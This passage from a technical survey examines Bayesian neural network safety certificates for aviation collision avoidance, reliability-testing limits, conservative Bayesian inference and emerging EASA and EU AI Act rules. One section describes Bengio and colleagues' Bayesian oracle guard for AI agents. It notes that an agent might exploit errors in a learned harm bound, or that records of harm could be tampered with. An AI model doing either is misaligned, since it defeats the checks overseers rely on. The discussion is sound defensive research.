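The collision-avoidance certificates each apply to one small box of encounters. To get a rate per flight hour, let $r$ be the number of encounters per hour, $\pi_i$ the share of encounters that fall in box $i$, and $L_i$ the certified lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ there, with $L_i=0$ if there is no certificate. Let $h$ be the probability that a wrong advisory leads to a collision. If the system makes one decision per encounter and draws a new network each time, the rate of collisions caused by wrong advisories is at most

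$$r\,h\sum_i\pi_i\,(1-L_i).$$

The certificates supply only the $L_i$. For illustration, suppose there is one encounter per 100 flight hours and one wrong advisory in 1,000 causes a collision. If every encounter falls in a box certified at exactly 0.98, the bound is $0.01\times0.001\times0.02=2\times10^{-7}$ per hour, or 200 times the requirement. If 1% of encounters fall in boxes without a certificate, the bound rises to $3\times10^{-7}$. If a new approach route at a busy airport raises that share to 10%, the bound rises to $1.2\times10^{-6}$, although no certificate has changed. The true rate could be far lower in all three cases, but the certificates cannot establish that. With these figures, meeting the requirement would take an average $L_i$ of 0.9999 over the encounters aircraft actually have.

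The formula also assumes that the safe output set is correct. If the specification names the wrong advisory for one encounter in 1,000, that error alone could add $10^{-8}$ per hour, and a network certified for those boxes would reliably give the wrong advice. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its environment, not the product in the real world. In other branches of engineering, a design margin can compensate for the mismatch, but they doubt that this works for software, where it is often unclear what would count as extra stress.

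A real encounter usually involves a series of decisions. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the conversion for a system that receives $K$ inputs per unit of time and fails on each with probability $p$:

$$P_{\text{failure}}(t)=1-(1-p)^{Kt}.$$

Digital flight control typically processes ten inputs per second. At that rate, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour flight requires a per-input failure probability of $p\approx2.8\times10^{-15}$. A system that failed independently on 2% of its inputs would fail every five seconds on average.

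Failures are often not independent, though, and whether they are depends partly on how the operator uses the posterior. Suppose exactly 2% of the posterior mass is unsafe on some box. If each of 1,000 aircraft gets its own network, drawn separately from the posterior, about 20 of them will carry an unsafe one. If the manufacturer draws a single network and installs it in the whole fleet, there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 aircraft have the same fault. The expected number of unsafe aircraft is 20 either way, but only with the shared network does a fault in one aircraft guarantee the same fault in any other aircraft it encounters.

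### The number of draws and the accuracy of the tail

A developer could try to raise the certified probability by verifying more networks. If $n$ independent draws from the approximate posterior $q$ all pass, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least $b$, provided $b^n\le0.05$.

| Claimed $P_{\text{safe}}$ | Draws needed, all safe |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 149 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |
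| 0.9999 | 29,956 |
| $1-10^{-6}$ | about 3 million |
| $1-10^{-9}$ | about 3 billion |

These draws require computer time rather than flight time. If the verifier took a millisecond per network, three billion draws would take about 35 days for a single box. That is feasible for a few boxes on many processors when $q$ is a Gaussian, but not when every draw requires a long HMC run.

The harder problem is that $q$ must be accurate far out in its tail. Suppose the output is Gaussian and the safety limit lies six standard deviations above the mean, which puts the unsafe mass at about $10^{-9}$. If the exact posterior's standard deviation is 10% larger than that of $q$, the exact unsafe mass is about $2.5\times10^{-8}$, or 25 times as much. For a certified probability of 0.98, the same error raises the unsafe mass only from 2% to 3.1%. A certificate with a higher certified probability is therefore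 much more sensitive to the prior and the approximation. Three billion passing draws would not reveal the error, because they would all come from $q$ rather than the exact posterior.

### What testing can demonstrate

The obvious alternative, running the system and counting failures, needs no distribution over weights but takes too long when failures must be very rare. Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated that a system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of $10^{10}$ hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

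Fixing faults as they appear does not help enough. Butler and Finelli used published data on six programs to fit a trend in how the failure probability fell with each bug removed, then extended the trend to the required level. Finding the last bug alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that rarely receives an input and can be tested much faster than real time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, a system that just met the requirement would fail after 1.3 years of testing on average. Collision avoidance might also qualify. If an encounter happens once per 100 hours and counts as one input, their formula gives about 116 days of testing. But the encounters would have to be simulated, so the result would be only as good as the simulator. Each kind of encounter would also have to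 be sampled as often as it occurs in real traffic, with a known correct advisory for each test. Butler and Finelli also warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by a Bayesian route, which they prefer to classical statistics. They assume a constant failure rate with a gamma prior, a flexible family of distributions for positive numbers with parameters $a$ and $b$. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

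$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a.$$

With a form of complete prior ignorance, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure becomes $t_0/(t_0+t)$, so a system that has run for a billion hours without failure has only even odds of surviving the next billion. A stronger prior can shorten the test, but then nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. With $a=1$, the median time to failure is $b$ before the test and $b+t_0$ after it. An assessor who wants a median of a million hours and can test for only 1,000 has to start with a prior median of 999,000.

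Littlewood and Strigini examined what evidence could justify believing that a system has ultra-high dependability. One source is the record of a development method. If ten earlier projects all succeeded and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is $11/12$, or about 92%. Formal proofs help, but leave open whether the formal model matches reality. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them, though not dramatically more. They concluded that no solution existed for validating ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software.

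A Bayesian certificate could in principle be one of those sources of prior belief, but an assessor would need a way to use it without overstating what it supports.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Strigini, Zhao, Littlewood, Bishop and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for this kind of problem. The assessor places a prior directly on the failure rate and fixes only the features of it they can defend. They then take the worst case over every prior with those features, as in the robust Bayesian analysis of the previous section.

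*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to road tests of autonomous vehicles. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. If a company aims to build a car 100 times safer, its engineering goal is $\epsilon=1.09\times10^{-10}$ fatalities per mile. Before any road test, the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the car meets this goal, based, for example, on simulations or on verification of a simple backup system that can stop the car. The assessor's only other assumption is a tiny lower limit on the fatality rate, because even a perfect driver can have a tyre burst.

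The claim to be supported is that the rate is at most $p$, here the human rate. With no fatalities in $n$ miles, the worst-case prior has all its mass at two points. It puts $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$, the highest rate that still meets the goal. The remaining $1-\theta$ goes just above $p$, where the car violates the claim but is as hard as possible to tell from a good one. Bayes' rule then gives a confidence in the claim of at least

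$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Setting this equal to the desired confidence $c$ and solving for $n$ gives, very nearly,

$$n=\frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}.$$

For $c=0.95$ the results are:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
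| 95% | 0 |

Classical statistics, as used in a well-known study by the research organisation RAND, requires 275 million miles. Conservative Bayesian inference can therefore require more or fewer, depending on $\theta$. The row for 90% requires only 69 million miles because most of the final confidence was there at the start, and the test only raises the odds in favour of the claim from 9 to 19. With a prior confidence of 95%, no test is needed. The method prevents the unspecified parts of a prior from adding unjustified confidence, but it cannot check $\theta$ itself.

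It also cannot support a claim of a rate below $\epsilon$, however much testing is done, because the assessor never stated any belief about lower rates. Failures increase the testing required. After one fatality, supporting a claim of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles with $\theta=0.9$ takes 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

Even with 90% prior confidence in an aircraft failure rate of $10^{-10}$ per hour, claiming a rate of $10^{-9}$ with 95% confidence takes about 830 million hours without failure. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need about 250 years to accumulate those hours.

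Retraining a neural network creates a new version, and Zhao and colleagues show that the old version's record supports the new one only to the extent that the assessor is confident the new one is no worse. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. With 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and with 80% about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch because the strong belief about the engineering goal applied only to the old version. A very long safe record can even increase the requirement, since it makes it more plausible that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one isn't. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which includes conservative Bayesian inference among its methods, likewise requires tests on the same software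 version.

A certificate for a Bayesian neural network would enter this calculation through $\theta$. Zhao and colleagues mention formal verification of neural networks as one possible source of prior confidence, and suggest starting from the fraction of similar systems, with similar proofs, that turned out to have no safety faults after long operation. $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the share of posterior mass that is safe on one box, whereas $\theta$ is the confidence that the whole system's failure rate meets a goal, so a certified $P_{\text{safe}}$ of 0.98 cannot be used directly as $\theta=0.98$. To connect them, an assessor would need to know how often systems certified at 0.98 later met such goals. The collision-avoidance, digit and traffic-sign studies cannot provide that record because they certify benchmarks, not systems in service.

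Which prior is most conservative depends on the quantity being assessed. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for a confidence bound is not the worst for the expected failure rate, and that using one in place of the other always gives an optimistic result. An assessor who needs the expected failure rate, as in the example at the start of this section, has to repeat the worst-case search for that rate.

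### What aviation rules and the AI Act ask for

European aviation rules for machine learning are not yet final. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses as of September. Another proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

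In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that an applicant has to show that the system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain. The evidence includes representative data, robustness tests, checks on abnormal and rare conditions, a link to the aircraft's safety assessment, and monitoring after deployment. The paper does not mention posterior probabilities or a threshold for them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) states that EASA sets objectives, such as defining the operational domain, but that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting them. An applicant could therefore offer a Bayesian certificate as evidence of robustness, but would have to persuade the agency that the method is suitable.

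The industry standard for the same purpose, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing it, gave June 2026 as the target for publication in their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). As of late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives 31 December.

The first issue of the standard will cover only models that learn offline from labelled data and do not change in service. A Bayesian network with a fixed posterior seems to fit this description, though the presentation does not discuss systems that draw new weights for each decision. The standard will also go no higher than assurance level C. The $10^{-9}$ requirement applies to level A, which is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, so the standard will exclude the systems for which a very strong certificate would matter most. The presentation treats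 a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A probability over weights has no obvious place in this scheme, except as supporting evidence for one of the standard's objectives.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the accuracy metrics they used and, where appropriate, protect the system against adversarial examples. The article does not specify a measure of robustness, so it neither requires nor rules out a posterior probability.

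It does not apply to aircraft directly. Instead, Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 15. Aviation therefore follows the timetable of EASA's rules. For most other high-risk systems, the original starting date was 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for many systems. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), from a European project on trustworthy AI, reports that new rules under the Act apply from 2 December 2026, so the original timetable is no longer reliable.

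Some older standards use probabilities. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends probabilistic testing but states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Those probabilities describe failures during tests, not posterior mass over network weights.

### Bayesian bounds on harm from AI agents

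A posterior can place much of its mass on safe hypotheses while a small set of dangerous ones remains plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guard for AI agents that uses those dangerous hypotheses instead of the average. The posterior is over theories of how the world works, and each theory predicts the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guard blocks the action if this probability is above a threshold under any sufficiently plausible theory.

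To decide which theories are plausible, the guard ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its own probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.6 |

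The average probability of harm is about 0.008, so a guard that used the average with a threshold of 0.05 would allow the action. A guard that uses the plausible set blocks the action at $\alpha=0.005$, because the set includes theory C, but allows it at $\alpha=0.05$, because the set excludes C. Theories under which the action is safe hold 99% of the probability mass, so the action would pass a safety certificate with a threshold of 0.98.

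Bengio and colleagues prove that the guard works if $\alpha$ is small enough. Let $\pi^*$ be the prior probability of the true theory. If $\alpha<\delta\pi^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest one in the plausible set, at any time and for any action. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability. It starts at $1/\pi^*$, and on average it does not increase as data arrive.
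2. A positive quantity that does not increase on average has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value.
3. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory therefore never falls below $\delta\pi^*$, which is more than $\alpha$.
4. The probabilities of any group of theories add up to at most 1, so the true theory always passes the test for plausibility, and the guard takes its prediction into account.

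The guarantee does not require independent data, which matters because an agent's actions influence what it observes. The prior need not be correct in every respect, but it must give the true theory a positive probability, and $\alpha$ must be small enough for that probability, which nobody knows. In the example with $\alpha=0.005$, a guarantee with $\delta=0.05$ requires the true theory to have a prior probability above 10%. If that probability is only one in a million, $\alpha$ must be below $5\times10^{-8}$, and the guard has to account for many far-fetched theories.

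A Bayesian neural network with a Gaussian prior does not meet the condition, because a continuous distribution gives every weight vector a probability of zero. Storing the weights at finite precision still leaves the typical network with too little prior probability for a useful bound, since 1,000 weights of 32 bits each allow about $10^{9633}$ possible networks. A useful bound would require grouping networks that behave alike into a manageable number of theories, and it would again depend on how much prior mass each group received.

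Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simple game. In each round, an agent chooses one of ten actions and gets a reward, and the game ends in an explosion if the reward is too high. The rewards depend on ten unknown binary values, so there are 1,024 possible settings, each with a prior probability of 1/1,024. A guarantee with $\delta=0.05$ would therefore need $\alpha$ below about 0.00005 (0.05/1,024).

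Over 10,000 games, very small values of $\alpha$ led to few explosions but also little reward, because the guard rejected almost every action. With $\alpha$ close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guard performed much like one that used the average probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. For actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, large values of $\alpha$ usually made the guard's estimate too low. Even a guard that used the true theory did badly with a threshold of 0.1, because 25 actions that each carry a 0.1 risk of explosion lead to one 93% of the time. Limiting the risk of each action therefore still lets risk accumulate over repeated decisions, as does limiting the risk of each encounter.

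Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how to limit the guard's overcaution, compute the posterior efficiently, or search quickly for the most alarming plausible theory. A complete theory of the world would be too large to handle, and someone has to translate an ordinary-language description of harm into an event with a probability. A learned estimate of the bound would contain errors that the agent might learn to exploit. They also point out that a theory predicting harm and a theory predicting *recorded* harm agree on all the data until someone tampers with the records, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them.

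### Uses that do not require a failure rate

Many engineering decisions don't require a failure rate. A developer choosing between two networks can compare their certificates if the priors, inference method and verifier are the same and the bounds are tight enough to separate the true values. If both certificates have the same bias, the comparison may be right even when the absolute numbers are wrong. A shared bias is plausible for two networks of similar size, but less so for a narrow and a wide one, because the errors of mean-field inference change with width.

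Certificates can also show where a system is weak, as the map of boxes did for strong turns. Engineers can run more simulated encounters in such regions even if they don't trust the exact percentages. A region that fails certification is worth testing further, even if the bound turns out to be loose. Some of the extra tests should cover certified regions, in case the prior or the approximation understates the uncertainty there.

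Certificates could also trigger a fallback. The aircraft could look up the current encounter in a precomputed table and hand over to a simpler system, or to the pilot, whenever the encounter falls in a box with no certificate. Zhao and colleagues note that manufacturers of autonomous vehicles already include separate safety subsystems, some of them simple enough for conventional verification. But multiplying the failure probabilities of the network and its fallback can underestimate how often both fail, because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, even separately developed systems tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose 1% of encounters are hard, and the network and the fallback each fail independently on 10% of these and never on the rest. Each then fails on one encounter in 1,000, and multiplying these rates gives a joint failure once in a million encounters, when both would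 actually fail once in 10,000.

In a safety case, the structured argument a developer presents to a regulator, a certificate can support a limited claim about robustness on stated inputs. How strongly it supports the claim depends on how much the regulator doubts its premises. Suppose a certificate gives 0.9999 as a degree of belief, and the regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that the prior or the specification is badly wrong, in which case the certificate supports no conclusion. From the certificate alone, the regulator can then conclude only that the claim has a probability of at least $0.95\times0.9999$, or just under 95%. Raising the certified figure to 0.999999 would barely change this bound. Testing the system with a failed sensor, or having a second team review the specification, would be more useful.

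A certificate should not be the only evidence for a high-stakes deployment. The verifier returns the same number whether or not the certificate's premises are true, so the developer also needs evidence that could come out differently if they are false, such as held-out tests, simulated faults or a monitored trial with a human in charge.

### What a certificate should disclose

A regulator can only judge the premises if the developer reports them. For a Bayesian neural network, this means at least:

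- the input sets and safe outputs, who decided which outputs are correct, and how often operational inputs fall in safe, unsafe, undecided and uncovered regions
- how the operator will use the posterior: one installed network, a new draw for each decision, or an average
- the prior and likelihood, including the variance in each layer, when the developer fixed them, and the certified probability under the prior alone
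- the temperature, including any weight on the KL term, how the developer chose it, and the certificate at $T=1$ for comparison
- the inference method and its diagnostics, such as whether separate HMC chains agree on $P_{\text{safe}}$, or how much it varies between restarts of variational inference
- the share of posterior mass that the verifier covered, and the gap between the lower and upper bounds
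- the lowest and highest certificates over a list of priors chosen in advance, along with how well each prior fits the data
- results on held-out data, reported separately for familiar inputs, shifted inputs and the rare situations that matter most for safety

The range over priors is probably the most informative item and the one most often missing, although computing it would be practical for networks as small as those in the collision-avoidance study.

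Held-out data also allow a direct check of the certificates. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 new encounters from boxes certified at 0.98 and draws a fresh network for each. If the certificates are valid, the expected number of wrong advisories is at most 20, so a count of 40 would be strong evidence of a fault in the verifier or the specification. The check takes little computation, and it would catch a bound that includes unverified weights if enough of those weights are unsafe. A count near zero would be reassuring about the verifier and the specification, but it would not show that the failure rate is close to one in a billion, or that the network is safe in encounters unlike those in the sample.
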